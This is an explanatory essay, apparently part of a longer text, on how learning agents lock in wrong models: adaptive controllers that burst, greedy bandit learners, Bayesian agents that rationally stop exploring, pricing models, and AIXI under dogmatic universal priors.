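An error that does little harm under one rule can also become dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose the agent that believes a = b = 1 is in a world where a = 2.854 and b = 4. This world lies on the same line, so the agent's predictions are right and its loss is only about 9 percent above the minimum. Then control effort is no longer penalized. The agent switches to K = −1 and expects every deviation to vanish in one step. The true closed loop is now 2.854 − 4 = −1.146, so each step reverses the deviation and makes it about 15 percent larger. The error could not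 be seen in the old data, because they all came from the old gain. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, makes the general point that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, and that a change of controller that an adaptive algorithm proposes may make the system unstable.

### How an untested model drifts and bursts

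An adaptive controller can get into the same trouble without the change of goal in the last example, because its estimates keep moving. Many learning rules discount old data to track a changing system. During a long quiet period, the informative readings lose their weight, and small disturbances push the estimates around. The result is *bursting*, in which the signals suddenly swing far out after a long stretch of smooth operation and then settle again. Anderson counts it among the failures that gave practitioners good reason to distrust adaptive control.

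A system with one state and two unknowns is enough to follow the process. Let the output y change at the rate −c·y + b·u. The agent holds estimates b̂ and ĉ, and wants deviations from the target to die away at a rate d. If its estimates are right, it achieves this with

u = (d/b̂)·target − ((d − ĉ)/b̂)·y

Once the output sits at a constant target, its rate of change is zero, so b·u = c·y. These readings determine only the ratio b/c. The estimates can slide along the line where b̂/ĉ has the right value, and no reading pulls them back. Putting the agent's rule into the true system, with the ratio correct, shows that deviations evolve like e^(s·t) with

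s = −b·d / b̂

Engineers call s the *pole*. Deviations shrink if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive. The agent always expects a pole of −d. Let b = c = 1 and d = 5, with time in minutes.

| Estimates b̂ and ĉ | Rule the agent uses | True pole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 5·target − 4·y | −5 |
| 0.5 | u = 10·target − 9·y | −10 |
| −0.1 | u = 51·y − 50·target | +50 |

With the target at 1 and the output exactly on it, all three rules give u = 1, so they can't be told apart from steady readings. When b̂ is 0.5, the system returns to its target faster than the agent intends. As b̂ falls towards zero, the gains become so large that a real system with delays would probably fail. Once b̂ is negative, the agent pushes in the wrong direction, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 5.5 seconds.

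The growing deviation also gives the agent the data it needs to correct its model. When the output reaches 1.1, the rule in the last row gives u = 6.1. The agent expects y to fall at a rate of 0.5, but it rises at a rate of 5. The steady readings had already shown that b = c. The new reading adds 6.1·b − 1.1·c = 5, so the only solution is b = c = 1. The estimates can now return to their true values and the controller becomes stable again, provided the system has survived the swing. The output then settles at its target and the drift starts again.

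The agent with the loose duct never gets this correction. Its gain is fixed and its closed loop behaves as its model predicts, so no reading ever contradicts the model. The drifting controller does get corrected, because its actual closed loop moves away from the predicted one. As long as the output stays at its target, the two errors look equally harmless.

*MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) shows the pattern in an agent that estimates but does not control. Two noisy sensors measure the same state, and the second multiplies it by an unknown factor. While the input is very small, noise dominates the readings and the estimate of the factor drifts. Each time an input of 1 brings informative data, the bad factor estimate causes a large error in the state estimate.

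Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, traced such bursts to signals with too little variety. Espana and Praly (1993) qualify this explanation and study the bursts as a problem in dynamics, related to chaos, so the exact timing and form of the bursts may depend on more than signal variety. Still, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, regard bursting as a risk for any dynamic system that someone tries to identify and control at the same time.

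### How much variety is enough

Persistent excitation, the engineers' usual guard against lock-in, prevents both the invisible error and the drift. To state it exactly, collect the signals that multiply the unknowns into a vector, v = (x, u) for the thermostat. The condition holds if there are a window length N and a number α > 0 such that, for every direction z of length 1,

the sum of (z·v)² over any N consecutive periods is at least α

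The words "any N consecutive periods" make the excitation persistent. A burst of varied data at the start doesn't count for later windows.

A fixed rule u = K·x violates the condition in the direction v = (−K, 1), because z·v is then always zero. For the agent with the loose duct, this direction is (0.618, 1). The gap between the believed values (1, 1) and the true values (0.382, 0) is also (0.618, 1), so the whole error lies in a direction about which the data carry no information. Campi and Kumar write that, in general, least-squares estimates converge to the truth in the directions that the signals excite, and any remaining error lies in the other directions.

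For a controller that follows a target signal, engineers can often check the condition on the target. In standard schemes for linear systems, the target must contain at least as many *spectral lines* as there are unknown parameters. A constant supplies one line, and each sine wave supplies two because it has a size and a timing. The system in the bursting example has two unknowns, so a single sine wave is enough but a constant target is not. With six unknowns, the target needs three sine waves of different frequencies.

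The count doesn't measure how fast the agent learns. In the bursting system, an output of sin(ωt) requires an input of sin(ωt) + ω·cos(ωt). When ω is very small, the second term almost vanishes, so the input and output move together nearly as they do at a constant target. In the least informative direction, the agent gains about 75 times as much information per unit of time at ω = 1 as at ω = 0.1, although both signals pass the count.

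The variation must also be large compared with the disturbances. Annaswamy and Fradkov distinguish two results from the 1970s and 1980s. Persistent excitation makes the estimates converge, and excitation that is large enough relative to the disturbances keeps the controller robust. Natural noise can supply some of this excitation. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, note that noise which reaches every state makes persistent excitation easier to establish when the inputs are also random. The noise helps much less under a fixed feedback rule, where the input does not vary independently.

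Persistent excitation is a stronger condition than controller identifiability because it covers every unknown, not only those that affect the current best rule. The agent lacked this extra knowledge when control effort was no longer penalized, and its new rule made the system unstable. But the variation that persistent excitation requires conflicts with the controller's purpose. The better a controller holds its output at a constant target, the less its data reveal about the system, so engineers who need a constant output have to add test signals or freeze the adaptation while the data are uninformative.

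## How learners that never experiment settle on wrong answers

The agent with the loose duct followed the same rule in every period. A learner that instead updates its estimate after each reading and acts on it will vary its actions, which could expose its errors. But the variation fades as the estimate settles, and chance can make it settle on a wrong value.

### Abandoning the better option

A learner chooses between two options in every period. One always pays 0.5, and the learner knows this. The other pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. The learner doesn't know this probability and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, its estimate is

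(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The learner is *greedy*, the usual term for certainty equivalence in bandit research. It uses the unknown option as long as the estimate is at least 0.5, which holds exactly when s is at least f. Once failures exceed successes, it switches to the known option and never switches back, because the known option gives no information about the unknown one.

The probability of this follows from a random walk. Let D be successes minus failures. It starts at 0, rises by 1 with probability 0.7 and falls by 1 with probability 0.3, and the learner quits when D reaches −1. Let h be the probability that D ever falls one step below its present value. Either the next try fails, or it succeeds and D must later fall by two steps, each with probability h:

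h = 0.3 + 0.7·h²

The solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. Since D tends to rise, it has some chance of never falling below its starting point, so h can't be 1. The learner therefore abandons the better option with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percent, and then loses an average of 0.2 per period forever.

When the learner abandons the option, it does so after the first try in 70 percent of cases and within five tries in about 91 percent. After a single failure, it estimates the option's average payoff at 1/3, but its beliefs still imply a 25 percent chance that the average is above 0.5. Ten compulsory tries at the start would lower the probability of abandoning the option to about 11 percent, though no fixed number would lower it to zero.

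The opposite mistake, overestimating an option, corrects itself because a greedy learner tries the option and sees the results. If the unknown option succeeded only 30 percent of the time, D would tend to fall and the learner would be certain to drop the option. The learner avoids options it underestimates, so it doesn't discover those errors.

### A conjecture and its refutation

Trying one slot machine gives no information about another. The prospects look better when a single formula links all actions, because then every reading bears on every action. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated a learner of this kind, with the response

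y = α + β·u + noise

The learner tries to bring y to a target by setting u. After each reading, it fits a line by least squares and chooses the u that would hit the target if the line were right, within fixed limits on u. In the simulations, this rule converged to the right value with probability one.

*Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (Lai and Robbins, 1982) disproved a six-year-old conjecture that the action always converges to the correct value. It showed that for some values of α and β, the action converges to a wrong value with positive probability, because it can get stuck at the upper or lower bound of its allowed range.

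Suppose the response is u plus noise, the target is 1, and u can range from 0 to 2. The learner first tries u = 1 and, because of noise, reads 2.5. It then tries u = 2 and reads 2. The line through these points slopes downwards, so the learner concludes that it should raise u to 4 to reach the target. Since u cannot exceed 2, it stays at 2. Further readings there average 2, as the line predicts, so the learner keeps trying to raise u when it should lower it, and the response stays above the target.

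*Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) proves that a seller who fits a demand line and always charges the price that looks best faces the same risk. Suppose average demand is 10 − p at price p, so the best price is 5, which earns 25 per period. The seller may charge at most 6 and starts with prices of 4 and 5, selling 5.2 and 4.6 units when the averages are 6 and 5. The fitted demand line is 7.6 − 0.6·p, which puts the best price at 6.33, so the seller charges 6. The line predicts sales of 4 at that price, which is also the true average. The seller keeps charging 6 and earns 24 per period, because average sales match the prediction.

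The proof shows that the price can stay at the upper limit in every period from the third onwards. As den Boer and Zwart acknowledge, the probability of this may be very small, and a manager who noticed the price stuck there would raise the limit. But that would not solve the problem, because a seller who believes that demand is 8 − (2/3)·p charges 6 even without a limit, and again sells 4 units on average, as predicted. In simulations, prices also settled at such values inside the permitted range.

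Every price between 0 and 10 except the best one has a false demand line that supports it in this way. The problem that Taylor and Anderson studied also has infinitely many self-confirming false lines, but away from the limits they are harmless because they all lead to the right action. If the learner expects its action to hit the target and the average response matches that expectation, the action does hit the target. In the pricing problem, the seller doesn't know what the best revenue is, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the price is right. This helps explain why Lai and Robbins could limit regret to the order of log T with a modified rule, while the lowest achievable regret in several pricing problems is of order √T.

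### A fixed point without information

Limits on the action are not essential to the failure. Keskin and Zeevi (2018), in *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, prove that a learner can get stuck even if it can take any action at all. Their basic response model is

y = b·u + noise

One application is a doctor who adjusts the dose of a drug. Here u is the difference from a standard dose whose average effect the doctor already knows, y is the resulting change in the patient's response, and b is the patients' sensitivity. After t patients, the least-squares estimate of b is

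b̂ = (sum of u·y) / (sum of u²)

The doctor then sets the next dose by a fixed rule that would be ideal if b̂ were correct. The theory allows any rule under which the dose rises with b̂, as long as the slope stays between two positive bounds. In the simulations, the dose is u = b̂ − 1.

If the estimate is exactly 1, the rule gives u = 0 and every patient gets the standard dose. The readings then contain only noise, so the estimate stays at 1. Keskin and Zeevi call this estimate the *uninformative estimate* and u = 0 the *uninformative control*. Together they form a fixed point of the learner's procedure.

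A learner with continuous noise will almost never land exactly on this point, but it can converge to it. Substituting the response model into the estimate gives

b̂ = b + M/J, where M = sum of u·noise and J = sum of u²

J measures the total information the learner has collected. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if J grows without limit and to the uninformative value if J stays finite. Their central theorem is that, whenever the true b differs from the uninformative value, the estimate has a positive probability of converging to that value. A positive probability that the learner's beliefs converge to something other than the truth is called *incomplete learning*.

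The estimate is drawn towards 1 because the dose scales the next correction. If the estimate is a small distance d from 1, the dose is also d, and the next reading multiplies d by roughly 1 + noise/J. This factor averages 1, but the product of many such factors can still shrink d towards zero, as happened with the turned-off controller's estimate. With noise of standard deviation 3, d typically shrinks once J is above about 2. The smaller doses then add less and less to J, so J can stay finite even over infinitely many patients.

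Keskin and Zeevi simulated 2,000 runs with a true b of 2.5, noise of standard deviation 3 and a first dose of 1. In 20 percent of the runs, the estimate of b converged to 1 and the dose converged to the standard dose, which was 1.5 below the ideal. When they extended the runs from 10,000 periods to 30,000, the same 20 percent were still stuck. In a version with a nonlinear response and twice as much noise, 30 percent of the runs got stuck.

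The learner avoids this trap if it can rule out the uninformative estimate in advance. If the doctor knows that b is at least 1.2 and never lets the estimate go below that, the dose always differs from the standard by at least 0.2. J then grows by at least 0.04 with every patient, and the estimate must converge to the true value. The lower bound on b keeps the ordinary doses informative, so the doctor doesn't need to experiment.

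If the average response at the standard dose is also unknown, the uninformative dose that can trap the learner is the average of all past doses, so it changes over time. Keskin and Zeevi ran a simulation where the right action was 1.1, and different runs converged to different wrong values. They leave the theory of this case to future work.

### Why a changing world may not help

Keskin and Zeevi tested whether a stuck learner would eventually notice its mistake if b itself kept changing. They used the same rule, noise and number of runs as before.

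| How b behaves | Share of runs stuck near 1 after 10,000 periods |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5 | 20% |
| Moves slowly back and forth between 2.5 and 4.5 | 20% |
| Wanders at random, with steps of standard deviation 1 | 45% |
| Rises as 1 + √(8·ln(t + 1)) | about 4% |
| Rises as 1 + 2·√t | under 5% |

The slow cycle does not help because b affects the readings only through b·u. If the dose is 0.01 above the standard (u = 0.01), raising b from 2.5 to 4.5 raises the average reading from 0.025 to 0.045, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3. Separating the two averages by two standard errors would take about 90,000 readings. Keskin and Zeevi prove that incomplete learning still has a positive probability whenever b stays within fixed bounds and eventually remains on one side of the uninformative estimate, at least some fixed distance away.

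If the doctor keeps varying the dose by a fixed amount, J grows in proportion to time and the estimate converges, but the same amount of variation in b adds nothing to J directly.

Larger random changes in b can make the learner get stuck more often. In this simulation, they more than doubled the share of stuck runs. This happens because b keeps returning to values near 1, where even a learner with a correct estimate would choose a dose close to the standard, and each return is another chance to get stuck.

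Steady drift away from 1 has the opposite effect. As b rises, the right dose moves further from the standard and the readings become stronger relative to the noise. The estimate then tends to follow b upwards before the doses become too small to teach anything. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the learner avoids the trap with probability at least 1 − ε if b stays above

1 + √(κ·ln(t + 1))

for a sufficiently large κ, which depends on the noise and on ε. If b also stays close enough to this path and eventually never falls, the relative error of the estimate ends up below ε with at least the same probability.

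This critical rate is sufficient but conservative. For the noise in the simulations and ε = 0.05, the theorem's formula requires a κ of about 410, but the learner did well with a κ of 8. Keskin and Zeevi attribute the particular growth rate to their method of proof. The direction of the changes matters more than their speed, since small changes help if they lead away from the uninformative estimate, and large ones do harm if they keep leading back to it. Keskin and Zeevi also show that a learner can avoid the trap by limiting how much past data it uses.

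### When greedy learning succeeds

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for when learners that never experiment can settle on a wrong answer, for problems with finitely many actions and candidate models. The paper calls a false model a *decoy* if the action it recommends is not truly the best but yields exactly the reward the model predicts. In the example with two options, a model in which the unknown option succeeds 40 percent of the time is a decoy. It recommends the known option, which does yield 0.5, so the learner sees no sign of the error and keeps missing the better option.

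If none of the candidate models is a decoy, the greedy learner's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each action, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's action forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The probability that the theorem guarantees can be tiny, so the risk of getting stuck may be far below 43 percent.

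Known structure can remove decoys. Suppose a learner is choosing between two slot machines and knows that their success rates add up to 1. If it keeps using a machine that succeeds 30 percent of the time, it learns that the other succeeds 70 percent of the time and switches. Few common structures are this informative. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all cases of several standard problems, including those in which the reward is a linear function of the action.

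Varied situations can also take the place of experiments. A doctor who always prescribes the drug that looks best still sees how it works in patients with different ages and conditions. If the reward is linear in the patients' features and those features vary enough for every drug, no decoys exist. Even small random differences between patients can suffice, though learning may then be slow. Decoys can reappear if the features don't vary in some relevant direction. They also reappear in most cases if the learner knows only that similar patients respond similarly, because it can then infer little about one group from readings on a very different group.

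Slivkins and colleagues show that when there are no decoys, any algorithm succeeds if it stops using an action once it is confident that it knows the action's reward and that a better one exists. A greedy learner succeeds in these cases more because the problem doesn't require deliberate exploration than because of how the learner works.

Prior knowledge plays a similar role in adaptive control. If the effect of a controller's input is known, its ordinary readings are enough to work out the carry-over. If the carry-over is known, they are enough to work out the effect of the input, as long as the best gain is not too close to zero. Vignola and colleagues recount that certainty equivalence keeps regret to a power of log T in both cases. Becker, Kumar and Wei found that a controller that minimises only the variance of its output does not need this knowledge, because its false estimates are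 harmless. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) describe these estimates as converging to a random multiple of the true parameters.

Prior knowledge has to be accurate. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) studies a controller that assumes its system is a mixture of known building blocks, which it might have learned from similar systems. It only has to estimate the proportions, so it can learn quickly from little data. If the building blocks are slightly wrong, its regret bound gains a term that grows linearly with time. This term starts small but eventually dominates, and the controller can't remove it without also revising the building blocks.

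For nonlinear systems, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* that regret can grow like a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes if the optimal policy is itself persistently exciting. Policies close to the optimal one are then informative too, so the controller can keep improving without added noise. If the optimal policy is not persistently exciting, their bound grows like the square root of the number of episodes.

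None of these control results fully justifies never experimenting. Wang and colleagues' controller first runs an exploratory policy to bring its estimate close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues' method also needs its warm-up of random movements, which must lengthen as T grows. If the probability of a bad start stayed fixed as T grew, the expected loss would grow in proportion to T, as it does for the learner that abandons the better option 43 percent of the time. Vignola and colleagues therefore make the length of the warm-up proportional to log T, which reduces that probability to about 1/T².

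A bad initial estimate can have permanent effects even without an unlucky reading. *Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang, 2021) describes a system with two inputs, which could be two heaters in the same room. If the learner's initial estimate of the second heater's effect is exactly zero, it never turns that heater on, so it never corrects that estimate, even as its estimate of the first heater's effect becomes more precise. Szpruch and colleagues solve this by scheduling separate exploration episodes.

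A learner that takes the future into account has a reason to experiment, but that reason can be too weak. Loertscher and McLennan show that if a learner concerned only with the present can get stuck on a wrong answer, so can one that gives the future a small enough positive weight.

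## When stopping is optimal by the agent's own beliefs

Even a Bayesian agent that values information correctly and follows the best possible policy given its beliefs can stop experimenting while it is still wrong. It stops when it expects to lose more by experimenting than it would gain from what it learns.

### What one more try is worth

Consider again the choice between a known option that yields 0.5 and an unknown one that yields 1 with probability 0.7. To simplify the calculation, suppose the learner knows that the unknown option's success rate is either 0.7 or 0.3 and initially considers both equally likely. Let q be the probability it assigns to 0.7. Each success multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by 7/3, and each failure divides them by 7/3. The greedy learner still abandons the better option 43 percent of the time.

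Now let the learner care about the future with a *discount factor* of 0.9, which means that a payoff in the next period counts for 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now. One more try costs it 0.2 − 0.4·q on average in the current period. If that try revealed the whole truth, the learner would gain 0.2 in every later period with probability q, which is worth

q · 0.2 · 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.8·q

The cost exceeds this benefit whenever q is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. As q falls towards zero, the benefit vanishes while the cost rises towards 0.2. The same happens with any discount factor below 1, because the total value of being right is then finite. A finite run of bad luck can therefore always push q low enough to end the experiments permanently.

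A real try reveals only part of the truth, so the learner quits earlier than this bound requires. Suppose it tries the option until new failures outnumber new successes by one, and let g be the average of γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of tries this takes. By the same reasoning as for the random walk earlier,

g = γ·(1 − p) + γ·p·g²

where p is the true success rate. With γ = 0.9, g is 0.345 if p is 0.7 and 0.805 if p is 0.3. Trying is worthwhile if q·(1 − 0.345) exceeds (1 − q)·(1 − 0.805), which holds when q is above about 23 percent. The learner therefore quits when failures outnumber successes by two, with q at about 16 percent.

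| Discount factor | Excess of failures at which the learner quits | Chance of abandoning the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 4 | 3.4% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.27% |

A more patient agent makes the error less often, but the error remains possible at any discount factor below 1. Moderate foresight may not help at all, since the learner with a discount factor of 0.5 behaves exactly like the greedy one.

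Rothschild (1974) brought this argument into economics in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. A shop that doesn't know its demand and can choose among a few prices is much like a gambler choosing among slot machines. Rothschild showed that even a shop that prices optimally may never learn its demand. Two shops with identical customers could then settle permanently on different prices because one had a bad first week. The problem can be worse if customers react strategically to the shop's experiments. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that a seller facing such customers often does best by posting prices that reveal nothing useful.

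### A price that teaches nothing

Every try in the slot-machine problem has a substantial cost. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that a seller may stop learning even when it can run cheaper experiments, such as changing its price by a penny.

In McLennan's model, customers arrive one at a time, hear a price, and either buy one unit or leave. The seller knows that one of two straight lines gives the probability of a sale. For example, at price p the probability could be

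steep line: 0.5 − 0.75·(p − 1)

flat line: 0.5 − 0.25·(p − 1)

The best price is about 0.83 if the steep line is true and 1.50 if the flat one is. At a price of 1, both lines give a 0.5 probability of a sale, so the seller can't learn which line is true from a sale or a refusal at that price.

Let w be the probability the seller gives to the steep line, and suppose first that the seller always charges the price that looks best now. At w = 0.75, this price is 0.90. A sale raises w to 0.767 and a refusal lowers it to 0.729. As w falls towards 0.5, the price moves towards 1, where the two lines give nearly the same predictions, so customers change w less and less. In this example, w never reaches or crosses 0.5. It must converge either to 1, which means the seller has learned the truth, or to 0.5, which means the price converges to 1.

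The chances follow from Bayes' rule, under which an agent can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. The seller therefore expects w to stay at 0.75 on average, so the limits 1 and 0.5 each have probability one half. The seller can become certain of the steep line only if that line is true, which has probability 0.75, so if the steep line is true, the seller learns this two times in three. If the flat line is true, the seller never finds out and earns about 11 percent less revenue than it could have.

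McLennan shows that even a seller that values the future can behave in the same way, for a range of discount factors above zero. At w = 0.5, moving the price from 1 to 1 + d costs about 0.5·d² in expected revenue. It also moves w up or down by about 0.25·d, and the value of that information is proportional to the square of the change, and so to d². Making the experiment smaller therefore reduces its cost and its benefit in the same proportion. Whether a small experiment is worthwhile depends on how much the seller values the future, and for an impatient seller no small experiment is.

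Here enough patience removes the trap. In the example, a second-order calculation shows that a price of 1 can't be optimal at w = 0.5 once the discount factor exceeds 16/17, or about 0.94. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explain that a very patient seller's optimal price has to jump across the uninformative price, so that at some belief two different prices are equally good.

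They also extend the result to any finite number of candidate models and explain when to expect it. Uninformative actions should be common when there are only two possible outcomes, such as sale or no sale, and mostly a coincidence otherwise. But a long history can also produce one. If the law has fixed a price for many years, the seller has ruled out every model that disagrees with the sales record at that price. The remaining models all predict the same sales at that price, so the seller can learn least from keeping it once free to choose.

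### How far patience helps

The optimal policy leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied an agent that discounts future payoffs over an infinite horizon, and found that under general conditions its beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that whether the agent learns completely depends crucially on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness.

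*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) summarizes results on several standard problems, which show that if an agent's prior includes the truth and the agent is patient enough, it will probably learn enough to take the truly best action. The table above fits this pattern.

Their own paper shows that the result changes when the prior gives the truth zero probability. In its example, a seller chooses among three prices, labelled −1, 0 and 1 after rescaling, and considers two models of its profit.

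| Price | Profit by model A | Profit by model B | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller that trusts model A charges 1 and earns −1.3 on average. This is closer to model B's prediction of −3 than to model A's prediction of 1, so the seller shifts towards model B. It then charges −1, and the evidence at that price favours model A. Charging 0 doesn't help the seller tell the models apart, because both predict the same profit at that price.

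Fudenberg and colleagues find a critical discount rate of 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in profits. A seller that discounts the future at a higher rate eventually settles on price 0 and remains undecided between the two models. Its error is harmless because 0 is the best price. A more patient seller never charges 0, because it always believes that a little more evidence will reveal which model is right. Neither model is good enough for more evidence to settle the question, so the seller goes back and forth between the other two prices forever and earns 1 less per period on average.

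### A late reward that the agent never looks for

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which the truth is in the prior and the agent still stops. Action 0 always pays ½. Action 1 pays nothing before some step i and 1 from that step on, or else it pays nothing forever. The agent gives the "never" case a prior probability of ½ and a start at step i the probability

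1 / (2·(i + 1)·(i + 2))

for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A start at step 0 thus has probability 1/4, and the probabilities for all the later steps add up to another 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9, and the values below are discounted averages per step, so always taking action 0 is worth 0.5.

At step 0, a single try of action 1 is worthwhile. With probability 1/4 it pays off at once and the agent earns 1 forever. Otherwise the agent loses one step and then earns ½ forever. The value is

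0.25·1 + 0.75·0.9·0.5 = 0.5875

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every start up to step 100. The prior probability of all later starts is only 1/204, against ½ for "never", so the agent now believes with probability 102/103 that action 1 will never pay. Another try at any later step is worth at most

(102/103)·0.45 + (1/103)·1 ≈ 0.455

The first term is the value if action 1 never pays, which is at most 0.9·0.5 because trying it wastes a step. The second term is generous, since it gives the agent the maximum reward from then on in every other case, but the total is still below 0.5. Waiting doesn't help, because action 0 pays 0.5 in all of these worlds and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

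The same bound shows that a failed try at any step from 9 onward, not just step 100, is the agent's last. With a discount factor of 0.99 this holds from step 99, and with 0.999 from step 999, so a more patient agent explores for longer but still stops. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 200, an agent that stopped trying it at step 100 gets half the reward it could have had from then on. The agent never ruled this world out, and its readings never contradict it.

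### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Such examples might be due to a narrow prior. AIXI is an idealised agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000, with the broadest prior that a computer program could express. It gives every computable environment a positive probability, usually with more weight on those that a shorter program can describe. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a perfectly rational learner.

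Hutter conjectured that AIXI would be *weakly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best available policy would go to zero. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) recounts that Laurent Orseau refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The refutation applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, however broad. The same paper proves that no computable agent can be weakly asymptotically optimal.

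A prior is *universal* if it gives every computable environment a positive probability. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for any computable policy, however bad, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it, as long as the policy's expected future reward isn't close to zero.

The proof is short. Let π be the policy, ξ the average of all computable environments under some ordinary universal prior, and ε a small positive number. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are discounted averages, so they do too. Now define a *feared environment* ν. As long as the agent does what π prescribes, ν behaves exactly like ξ. From the first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0 forever. The *dogmatic prior* mixes the two:

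ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ

This prior is still universal because the mixture includes ξ, which covers every computable environment. The weights sum to less than 1, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters here.

Suppose the agent has obeyed π so far and has seen some history h. Since ν copies ξ for an obedient agent, both give h the same probability, and Bayes' rule yields

weight of ν = ½·ν(h) / (½·ν(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

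The history cancels out, so the weight is the same after a million steps as it was at the start. If the agent continues to obey, both environments promise the same value V, the value of π under ξ. If it deviates, ν pays nothing and ξ pays at most 1, so deviating is worth at most

(1/(1 + ε))·0 + (ε/(1 + ε))·1 = ε/(1 + ε)

This is less than ε. As long as V is greater than ε, obeying is therefore the only optimal action.

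With ε = 0.1, the feared environment keeps a weight of 0.909 and deviating is worth at most 0.091. Suppose π means always pressing the left of two buttons, which pays 0.3 per step, while the right button would pay 0.8. Since 0.3 is more than 0.091, the agent presses the left button forever. It could have reason to try the right button only if the value it expects from π fell to 0.1 or below. A smaller ε gives the agent even less reason to deviate. At ε = 0.01, deviating is worth less than 0.01.

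The agent's predictions are excellent throughout. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but in general not of the actions it doesn't take. The agent with the loose duct kept its wrong model because of the same gap. Here the agent is wrong about what would happen if it disobeyed, and it collects no data on that because it obeys.

The choice of prior matters far less for an agent that only predicts. A predictor using a universal prior sees the next symbol of a sequence regardless of its guess, so every mistake counts against the model that caused it. Changing the reference computer, which determines which programs are short, therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI lacks this guarantee because its prior influences its actions, and its actions determine which mistakes it discovers.

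The theorem shows that a prior's breadth alone doesn't protect an agent from locking in a mistaken model. Nobody has to give an agent a dogmatic prior, though, and the theorem doesn't establish that ordinary priors are nearly as bad. Excluding dogmatic priors would require an independent reason to prefer some reference computers over others, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find a natural choice have failed. They suggest adding a separate exploration component to AIXI or making it optimistic about what it hasn't tried.

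### An experiment that never takes place

The agents above could have run the missing test at any time. Sometimes, though, deciding to run a test keeps the agent from reaching the situation where it could run it. In a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and can tell perfectly whether the traveller will pay for the ride once they are in town. The driver gives a lift only to travellers who will pay.

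Suppose this happens repeatedly, with the traveller losing 100 each time the driver leaves it behind and paying a fare of 10 for each ride. A learning agent that has always paid plans to refuse the next time it is in town, to find out what happens. The driver foresees this and leaves it in the desert. Because the agent hasn't reached town, it keeps its plan, and the driver leaves it behind again in the next round. In this failure, called *stuck exploration*, the agent loses 100 per round and never carries out the experiment. The failure depends on the agent keeping its plan until it has carried it out. An agent that reconsidered the plan after every bad round would escape.

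One remedy is to schedule the experiment by date, for instance by planning to refuse only in a pseudo-random one in twenty rounds. The average loss is then 14.5 per round, against 10 for an agent that always pays. But the agent still never refuses in town, because it doesn't reach town in the rounds when it plans to refuse. If it believes that the police would fine it 500 for refusing, no number of rounds will correct that belief. The error is harmless with this driver, but it could become costly with one who can't read intentions.

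The agent could also learn from its records that the driver leaves it behind in exactly the rounds set aside for refusing. An agent that treats its own plans as evidence could infer that the driver is predicting it. AIXI can't directly draw this conclusion, because it models its actions as inputs that reach the environment from outside.

### Whether an optimal agent has made a mistake

Each of these agents weighed the value of information correctly, and by its own beliefs no other policy does better on average, so arguably none of them did anything wrong. No sensible agent tests everything. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great height, and sensibly never tried it. They prove that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal everywhere ends up destroyed or incapacitated.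 They propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Given their theorem, they consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring.

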